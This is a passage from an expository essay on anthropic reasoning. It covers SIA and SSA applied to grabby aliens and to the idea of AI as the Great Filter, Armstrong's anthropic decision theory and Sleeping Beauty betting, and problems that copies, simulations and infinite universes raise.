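where s depends on the history of planet formation and the expansion of the universe. The first term is the SIA update, which counts against very low rates. The second is the share of space that is still free, which counts against very high ones. Olson starts with a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of α. After the update, 90% of the probability lies within a factor of about 60.

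He also finds that the chance of at least one such civilisation being visible from Earth is 1 − v³, where v is the speed at which they expand, as a fraction of the speed of light. The chance is 49% at 80% of the speed of light but only 3% at 99%, because very fast civilisations arrive soon after their light does.

### Hanson's grabby aliens

In 2021, the economist Robin Hanson and three colleagues gave a different argument for expanding aliens. Small stars last for trillions of years, so most of the time in which life could evolve seems to lie ahead, and humanity looks strangely early at 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. Hanson and his colleagues explain this with "grabby" aliens, which spread at nearly the speed of light and prevent new civilisations from evolving in the space they take. If these aliens are common enough, they will fill the universe before long, and no new civilisation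 could evolve much later than ours did.

Armstrong objects that this answers an SSA question. If grabby aliens are either moderately close or very far away, and humans were equally likely to evolve by now in both cases, SIA doesn't change the odds. SSA favours the closer aliens, because they prevent the later observers who would make our date look unusually early. Hanson replied that we should be more willing to believe theories that make our observations less surprising, and that SSA does this by favouring theories that make our early date less surprising. Armstrong thinks Hanson is confusing theories with questions, because a surprising answer is no reason to ask a different question, even though a surprising observation can count against a theory. The SSA answer also depends on the reference class. If it includes the observers that grabby aliens create, humans are rare exceptions in a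 universe full of those observers, and the preference for closer aliens may disappear.

A commenter pointed out that SIA is not neutral in practice. If life starts easily, aliens are more likely to be close, and there are also more planets with people like us. Armstrong agreed and limited his claim to theories that differ only in how often civilisations become grabby.

Tristan Cook later built a larger model of grabby civilisations and applied both methods to it. For SSA, the table uses a reference class of observers in civilisations that have not become grabby, the class Hanson's argument implies.

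| Prior for how common civilisations are | Chance we are alone in the observable universe, SIA | Same, SSA |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Under 0.1% | 64% |
| Balanced | Under 0.1% | 85% |
| Pessimistic | Under 0.1% | 92% |

Cook's SSA results contradict Hanson's. An SSA reasoner can also make humanity typical by concluding that planets around long-lived stars can't support advanced life. She should expect grabby aliens only if she is already confident that such planets can. The choice between SIA and SSA matters far more here than the choice between Cook's priors.

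Lukas Finnveden had reached a similar SIA result in 2019. He assumed that civilisations travel at 80% of the speed of light, and found that others would, on average, get to 95% of the space within our reach before us. Without us, they would eventually reach 64% of the remainder, leaving less than 2% of the total empty. A 2025 review of such estimates reports a lower figure from Cook's model, in which others could reach about 84% of the resources available to us. That figure gives extra weight to worlds where a civilisation from Earth could achieve more, which tend to be less crowded.

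Finnveden's estimate was the most pessimistic about alien life of the three the review compared before any update on our existence, yet he ended with an almost full universe. SIA shifts a wide prior up to the highest density of alien life consistent with the empty sky, so the lower end of the prior hardly matters as long as the prior gives some real weight to densities near that limit.

### AI and the Great Filter

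The Great Filter is Hanson's name for whatever stops dead matter from becoming expanding, lasting life. It may lie behind us, for instance if life rarely begins, or ahead of us, if civilisations like ours usually destroy themselves. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) considers whether AI could be what destroys them.

Gregory Lewis had already argued against this in *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"). An AI that destroys its makers and then spreads through space for resources is itself expanding, lasting life. If many civilisations had built one, we should see the results, or one of them should have reached us. So the more someone believes the filter lies ahead, the less she should think an expanding AI is the main danger. Al-Sibai's *Paper Claims AI May Be a Civilization-Destroying “Great Filter”* quotes a warning from Bailey's paper that it may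 be unwise to signal our existence to an alien AI. But an AI that could threaten us from another star would have outlived its makers, so it would be poor evidence for a filter.

Lewis's argument doesn't rule out that the filter is an AI that destroys its makers and has no interest in anything beyond its own solar system. A weaker reply to Lewis is that AIs that do spread might travel so fast that nobody sees them coming. At 99.9% of the speed of light, a wave of probes would cross the galaxy only about 100 years behind its own light. But a commenter answered that this wouldn't explain why nobody has already taken over our planet. If fast-spreading AIs were common, most young civilisations with empty skies would have appeared earlier in the universe's history than we did.

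Neither his argument nor any of the population estimates gives the chance of an AI catastrophe. Lewis allows that a planet might have one chance in a googol (10^100) of producing intelligent life, and that nine in ten of the civilisations that build advanced AI might fail to control it. With intelligent life that rare, the sky would look just as empty if all of them controlled their AI.

SIA does give some reason to worry about our future. Katja Grace argued in 2010 that our existence makes it more likely that many civilisations reach our stage, so the lack of visible aliens implies that few of them go on to expand. In the world that best fits the evidence in Cook's model, only about 2.5% do. But Cook counts a hostile AI that spreads through space as an expanding civilisation, so the argument supports worrying about other failures, such as extinction without a successor or never expanding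 into space.

Finnveden estimates that if humanity dies out, other civilisations will eventually take 64% of the space we would have reached first. This figure stayed between about 50% and 80% when he varied his assumptions. If those civilisations use the space as well as we would, preventing our extinction is worth only 36% as much as it would be if the space stayed empty. If they use it half as well, it is worth 68% as much, and if they do as much harm as we would do good, 164%. Work that makes our future better keeps its full value in every case. Finnveden concludes that people who think alien settlement would be good have some reason to prefer that work to preventing extinction from pandemics or nuclear war. He counts AI alignment as work that improves the future, because a hostile AI from Earth would probably settle the same galaxies and keep other civilisations out of them.

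## What to do when there are copies, simulations or infinities

The simple rule works when only one observer in each possible world has a given set of experiences. To check this, a person can ask whether any theory she takes seriously implies that someone else has exactly her memories and sensations, and whether the number of such people depends on what she is trying to find out. The rule works for the woman in the bunker, because nobody else shares her memories whether or not the Cold War was stable. It may fail for a woman whom scientists may have duplicated in her sleep. It may also fail for someone who may have forgotten an earlier day, because two moments of one life can then feel identical.

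In these cases Armstrong stops asking what she should believe and asks which action is best.

### A bet on Sleeping Beauty's coin

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) turns the Sleeping Beauty problem into a bet. Beauty wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails. Suppose that at every waking someone offers her a coupon that costs £x and pays £1 if the coin landed heads. (Armstrong's coupon pays on tails, but the reasoning is the same.) Beauty can decide whether to buy it in three steps.

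1. Treat her choices as linked. The wakings are indistinguishable, so whatever she decides at one she will decide at the other. On tails she buys two coupons or none.
2. Use the ordinary probability of each world, which is 1/2 for heads and 1/2 for tails.
3. Work out what buying is worth by her own values, and buy if the result is positive.

If she adds up the gains and losses from all her wakings, buying is worth

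1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−2x) = 1/2 − 3x/2

so she should buy at any price below 1/3. If she averages over the wakings in each world instead, the two losses on tails count as one, and buying is worth

1/2 × (1 − x) + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/2 − x

so she should buy below 1/2. These prices match the probabilities of heads under SIA and SSA, and Armstrong therefore calls the two kinds of behaviour SIA-like and SSA-like. But neither Beauty has had to decide how likely heads is now that she is awake.

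The first step is easiest to defend when Beauty exists on Sunday, before the experiment. She has no copies yet, nobody disputes her probabilities, and she can commit herself to the policy she wants her later selves to follow. In Bostrom's "incubator" version there is no Sunday, because a machine creates one person on heads and two on tails. Armstrong argues that this shouldn't matter if the choices, payoffs and probabilities are the same. Suppose Beauty had forgotten everything before Monday, and someone offered to sell her those memories back while she made her decision. She would have no reason to buy them, because they wouldn't help her decide.

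ADT extends this method to people who aren't identical. A "linking" restricts the combinations of choices that two agents can make, and it is self-confirming if it becomes true when both agents believe it. For two identical people, "We will choose alike" is self-confirming but "We will choose differently" is not, because they would choose alike even if they believed they wouldn't. An ADT agent adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone who would do the same, then maximises her expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. ADT is therefore a version of updateless decision theory, in which agents choose the policy that looks best before they learn where they are.

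The extension of anthropic decision theory (ADT) beyond identical copies is incomplete. Agents with different interests may prefer different ways of linking their decisions, and ADT needs an agreed way to divide the gains between them. Armstrong sets this bargaining problem aside and makes a weaker claim for the general theory than for the case of identical copies.

### How the answer depends on what she values

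Someone who cares only about a cause will add up the gains from all her wakings, because every pound she wins can go towards it. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory I*, calls such people selfless and gives saving the rainforests as an example. Total utilitarians also add up the gains, but average utilitarians who count only Beauty's copies will average them.

An average utilitarian who also cares about N strangers should buy at any price below (N + 2)/(3N + 4). This threshold is 1/2 with no strangers, about 0.43 with one and 0.35 with ten, and it approaches 1/3 as N grows. It equals the probability of heads that SSA gives if she includes the same strangers in her reference class. The arbitrary choice of reference class is replaced by a choice of whom to care about, which she can at least have reasons for.

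Selfishness is harder to pin down. Suppose the incubator creates either Beauty or Snow White on heads, with equal chances, and both on tails. They are identical apart from their names. If Beauty values only the particular body that is hers, a heads world containing only Snow White is worth nothing to her, and buying is worth

1/4 × (1 − x) + 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × (−x) = 1/4 − 3x/4

Her break-even price is 1/3. But if she cares about whoever exists on heads, because that person would be psychologically identical to her, the price is 1/2. She does not value the other woman on tails in either case. Armstrong takes the difference in price as a sign that selfishness is not a stable concept. He also needs the principle that people with the same linked choices and the same payoffs should act alike. A causal decision theorist, who counts only what her own choice causes, could reject that principle.

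This distinction affects Armstrong's treatment of the presumptuous philosopher. He says a selfish philosopher would bet on the two universes at even odds, but by his own reasoning that is right only for psychological selfishness. A total utilitarian philosopher would bet on the larger universe even at extremely unfavourable odds, but only because the philosopher's many copies there would all win the same bet.

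ADT treats the Doomsday argument similarly. Suppose event X has a probability of 1/2 and would ensure humanity's survival, so that 100 trillion people live in total instead of 100 billion. Event Y is equally likely and has nothing to do with survival. An average utilitarian can choose a coupon that pays £1 if X happens or one that pays £1 if Y happens. A pound raises the average a thousand times as much in the smaller population, and only the Y coupon can pay out there, so she values the Y coupon about 500 times as highly as the X coupon. She seems to expect doom, even though she gives X and Y the same probability. A total utilitarian would be indifferent between the coupons. Armstrong concludes that the apparent fear of extinction is a quirk of averaging. This explains the bets well, but it won't satisfy someone who only wants to know how likely extinction is.

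### Counting the copies twice

Beauty can reach a price of 1/3 in two ways. She can give heads a probability of 1/2 and count the losses at both wakings, or she can give heads a probability of 1/3 and count only the waking she is in. She goes wrong if she does both. Buying then seems to be worth

1/3 × (1 − x) + 2/3 × (−2x) = 1/3 − 5x/3

and she refuses to pay more than 1/5.

| Probability of heads | Whose gains she counts | Break-even price |
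|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (SSA) | This waking only | 1/2 |
| 1/2 (SSA) | Every waking | 1/3 |
| 1/3 (SIA) | This waking only | 1/3 |
| 1/3 (SIA) | Every waking | 1/5 |

The mistake costs her money. Over 100 heads runs and 100 tails runs, buying the coupons at a price of 1/4 would win her £75 on heads and lose her £50 on tails, a net gain of £25, but she turns them down. She would also pay up to 4/5 for a coupon that pays on tails, and at a price of 3/4 she would lose a net £25 over the same runs.

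The two middle rows show why nobody can infer a person's anthropic probabilities from her bets. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence of what her copies will choose. Armstrong points out that if she uses SSA, she generally acts the same way as a causal decision theorist who uses SIA.

The last row is what an evidential decision theorist gets if she accepts SIA and cares about the total. Anthony DiGiovanni, who has defended combining evidential decision theory with anthropic updating, replies that credences should follow the evidence rather than be fitted to decisions, and that a poor betting record is not evidence about the coin. This position is consistent, but anyone who holds it must accept that on Sunday she would pay to stop her later selves from acting on it.

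Another response is to keep causal decision theory and look for beliefs that make it work, as SIA does for the coupon. In 2024, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proved that, under certain conditions, modified anthropic beliefs allow a causal decision theorist to choose the policy that would have been best in advance. Even with those beliefs, she may end up with a worse policy. Suppose pressing a button costs Beauty £1 at each waking, and she gets £10 on tails if she presses it both times. Always pressing earns her £3.50 on average. But if she expects not to press at the other waking, pressing now just loses her £1, so she doesn't press. She reasons the same way at the other waking, so her expectation is correct. An ADT agent compares always pressing with never pressing, and so presses.

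Bets are a common argument for SIA all the same. *Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) has Beauty maximise the growth rate of her wealth, a policy known as the Kelly criterion. Suppose she stakes a fraction f of her money on tails, at even odds, whenever she wakes. Her average growth is

1/2 × ln(1 − f) + 1/2 × 2 ln(1 + f)

which is largest when f is 1/3. A gambler with a 2/3 chance of winning a single bet at even odds should stake the same fraction, so Beauty bets as if tails had a probability of 2/3. The factor of 2 appears because on tails her second bet builds on her first. If the wakers were two people with separate purses and Beauty cared about their average growth, the 2 would disappear and the best stake would be zero, as it is for someone who thinks tails has a probability of 1/2. This is Armstrong's general complaint about betting arguments for SIA: they assume something about how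 the copies value one another.

### When one person becomes two

A person might still want a probability for heads. The LessWrong series that opens with the booby-trapped road argues that no theory can give fully consistent probabilities when researchers copy an existing person. Armstrong evidently wrote the series, since he links to the ADT paper as "my old conclusion" in the comments on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result*, which simplifies the proof.

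The proof uses a version of Sleeping Beauty without memory loss. Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she wakes on Monday in room 1. If it lands tails, the researchers duplicate her, and one Beauty wakes in each room. On Tuesday each Beauty learns her room number.

Armstrong asks for a condition that he calls simple Bayes. If at most one person in each world has Beauty's exact history, she should update as an outsider would on learning that somebody with that history exists. On Sunday this gives heads a probability of 1/2. On Tuesday, somebody in room 1 exists on either result, so a Beauty in room 1 also says 1/2, while a Beauty in room 2 says 0. Now the law of total probability requires that

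P(heads) = P(heads | room 1) × P(room 1) + P(heads | room 2) × P(room 2)

Putting in the numbers gives 1/2 = 1/2 × P(room 1), so Beauty would have to be certain on Sunday that she will wake in room 1. But if the coin lands tails, one Beauty wakes in room 2, so no theory can satisfy all the assumptions.

| Theory | Heads on Sunday | Heads on Monday | Heads on Tuesday, in room 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
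| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| SSA, counting only Beauty's copies | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| SIA applied to complete future histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Under SIA, Beauty's probabilities change overnight even though she knew exactly what she would experience on waking. If the researchers planned to make a billion copies on tails, she would know on Sunday that she would wake up almost certain of tails. The last row is worse, since it gives odds of 1 to 2 on a fair coin that nobody has tossed.

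Several readers of the original proof rejected simple Bayes and preferred the SSA row. They argued that Beauty was certain to wake in room 1 on heads but had only a half chance of doing so on tails, so learning that she is in room 1 should favour heads by 2 to 1. Armstrong replies that once she knows which person she is, it shouldn't matter that she might have been somebody else. He prefers SIA because it gives odd results only at the moment of copying, whereas SSA gives an odd answer on Tuesday, when nothing unusual is happening. The proof can't settle this disagreement, because it shows only that the conditions conflict, not which one to drop.

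Births and deaths cause no inconsistency, and neither do copies who already exist and later come to differ. Inconsistency arises when one stream of experience splits into two, or two merge into one. False memories can also cause it. A commenter on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* described a Beauty who is never copied, but who on tails acquires a false memory of having answered a question about the coin. On heads she really does hear the question, and because she doesn't yet remember answering it, she knows that the coin landed heads. Once she answers, her memories are the same as they would have been on tails, so she should no longer be certain. Armstrong accepted the example and counts false memory as a kind of anthropic problem.

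ADT avoids the inconsistency because the Beauty of Sunday chooses a policy for everyone who will wake, and never needs a probability for Monday.

### Simulations

Simulations are difficult for a different reason: a simulated person's observations may be poor evidence about the world outside the simulation. Bostrom's simulation argument concerns "ancestor simulations", which future civilisations might run of people like us. Armstrong doubts that such civilisations would simulate a fair sample of their own past. If they didn't, we can't assume that their world resembles ours, and even a small bias in their choices could make worlds like theirs much more or much less likely than ours appears to be. A proper calculation would require a prior over every possible conscious being, which would determine most of the answer, as well as a way of telling which beings are simulated and an account of who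 would simulate humans.

ADT can sometimes work without that calculation. Suppose a woman cares only about rainforests in the unsimulated world, and her simulated copies cannot affect them. Her copies will do whatever she does, but only the unsimulated woman's choice affects the rainforests, so she should act as though she were unsimulated, however many copies she has. If she also cares about the copies' welfare, she does need the missing calculation, because her decision then depends on roughly how many copies there are and how much her choice would harm them.

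### Infinite universes

In an infinite universe that varies at random, everything possible happens infinitely often, so there are infinitely many copies of everyone. Some of them are Boltzmann brains that happen to have the right false memories. In 2021, Armstrong considered this a problem for probability in general and suggested a way to handle it. To find the probability of X given Y, he draws a sphere around some point, counts the observers inside it who observe Y, and takes the fraction of them who also observe X. If this fraction approaches a limit as the sphere grows, and the limit is the same wherever the centre is, that limit is the probability.

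The spheres matter because infinite totals have no definite ratio. If there are infinitely many ordinary observers and infinitely many Boltzmann brains, someone could pair them one to one, or match each ordinary observer with a thousand brains. But within any large volume, Boltzmann brains are extremely rare. The method works equally well whether Y is "we exist" or "we observe gravity". Armstrong acknowledges that the radius of a sphere isn't well defined in relativistic spacetime, and that other ways of taking the limit may answer other questions.

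His later series more cautiously limits the simple rule to regions small enough to contain no duplicates, such as the observable universe, and describes problems specific to SIA. Because SIA multiplies each world's probability by its number of copies of the reasoner, it can't compare two worlds that each contain infinitely many copies. If every possible observation occurs infinitely often in every world, someone using SIA can never learn anything. SIA can also fail when every world is finite. Suppose there is a probability of 1/2 that the world contains two copies of someone, 1/4 that it contains four, 1/8 that it contains eight, and so on. After multiplication every world has a weight of 1, and infinitely many equal weights can't be rescaled to add up to 1.

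So the 2021 claim is only partly right. Infinity is no reason to ignore our existence as evidence, and using growing spheres can give sensible proportions within a single universe. But SIA also has to compare whole universes by counting copies, which ordinary inferences about gravity don't require. This problem also undermines a popular argument that SIA proves the universe is infinite because it always favours worlds with more copies of us. The argument relies on SIA in infinite worlds, where counting copies stops working.

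Infinities cause fewer problems for ADT, but Armstrong goes too far in saying that it works as usual if either utilities are bounded or there are finitely many options. If a total utilitarian has infinitely many copies on both heads and tails, buying the coupon brings an infinite gain on heads and an infinite loss on tails. She can't average those, even though she has only two options.

Armstrong's proposed repair is distributional SIA, or D-SIA, which replaces the number of copies with a measure of how evenly a world is divided among types of observer. Each world w has a prior P(w) and a probability distribution over the types of observer that someone might be in it. If these types have probabilities m₁, m₂, m₃ and so on, the new weight of the world is

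P(w) / (m₁² + m₂² + m₃² + …)

With n equally likely types, the sum is 1/n and the world's weight is multiplied by n, just as in ordinary SIA. Suppose there are infinitely many galaxies with two rooms each, and a single coin decides whether a Beauty wakes in room 1 of every galaxy (heads) or in both rooms (tails). Infinitely many Beauties wake either way. D-SIA uses one type on heads and two equally likely types on tails, so the factors are 1 and 2, and heads has probability 1/3.

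When the types have unequal probabilities, the rare ones have little effect on the factor. Two types with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a factor of about 1.2, whereas counting the types would give 2, so adding a few Boltzmann brains changes almost nothing. Even infinitely many types can have only a modest effect. If their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the factor is 3.

The factor for any one world is finite, but the weights of all the worlds can add up to infinity, as in the example with two, four and eight copies. Armstrong prevents this by requiring every world to have at least one type with a probability of at least some fixed ε, which keeps every factor below 1/ε². This restricts the allowed priors, and he offers no evidence that the true prior meets the requirement.

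The result of D-SIA also depends on when a person applies it. If she is in the world with types of 0.9 and 0.1 and discovers that she is the rarer type, the world keeps about 0.12 of its prior weight if she applied the factor before the discovery. If she applies it afterwards, only one type is left and the world keeps all of its prior weight. The ratio between the two results averages 1 over her possible discoveries, but she still has to choose a starting point, which ordinary SIA doesn't require. She must also decide whether identical regions of an infinite universe contain one type of observer or many, and that choice largely determines whether D-SIA favours an infinite universe. Because D-SIA agrees with SIA when the types are equally likely, it doesn't remove the inconsistency that arises when one person becomes two.
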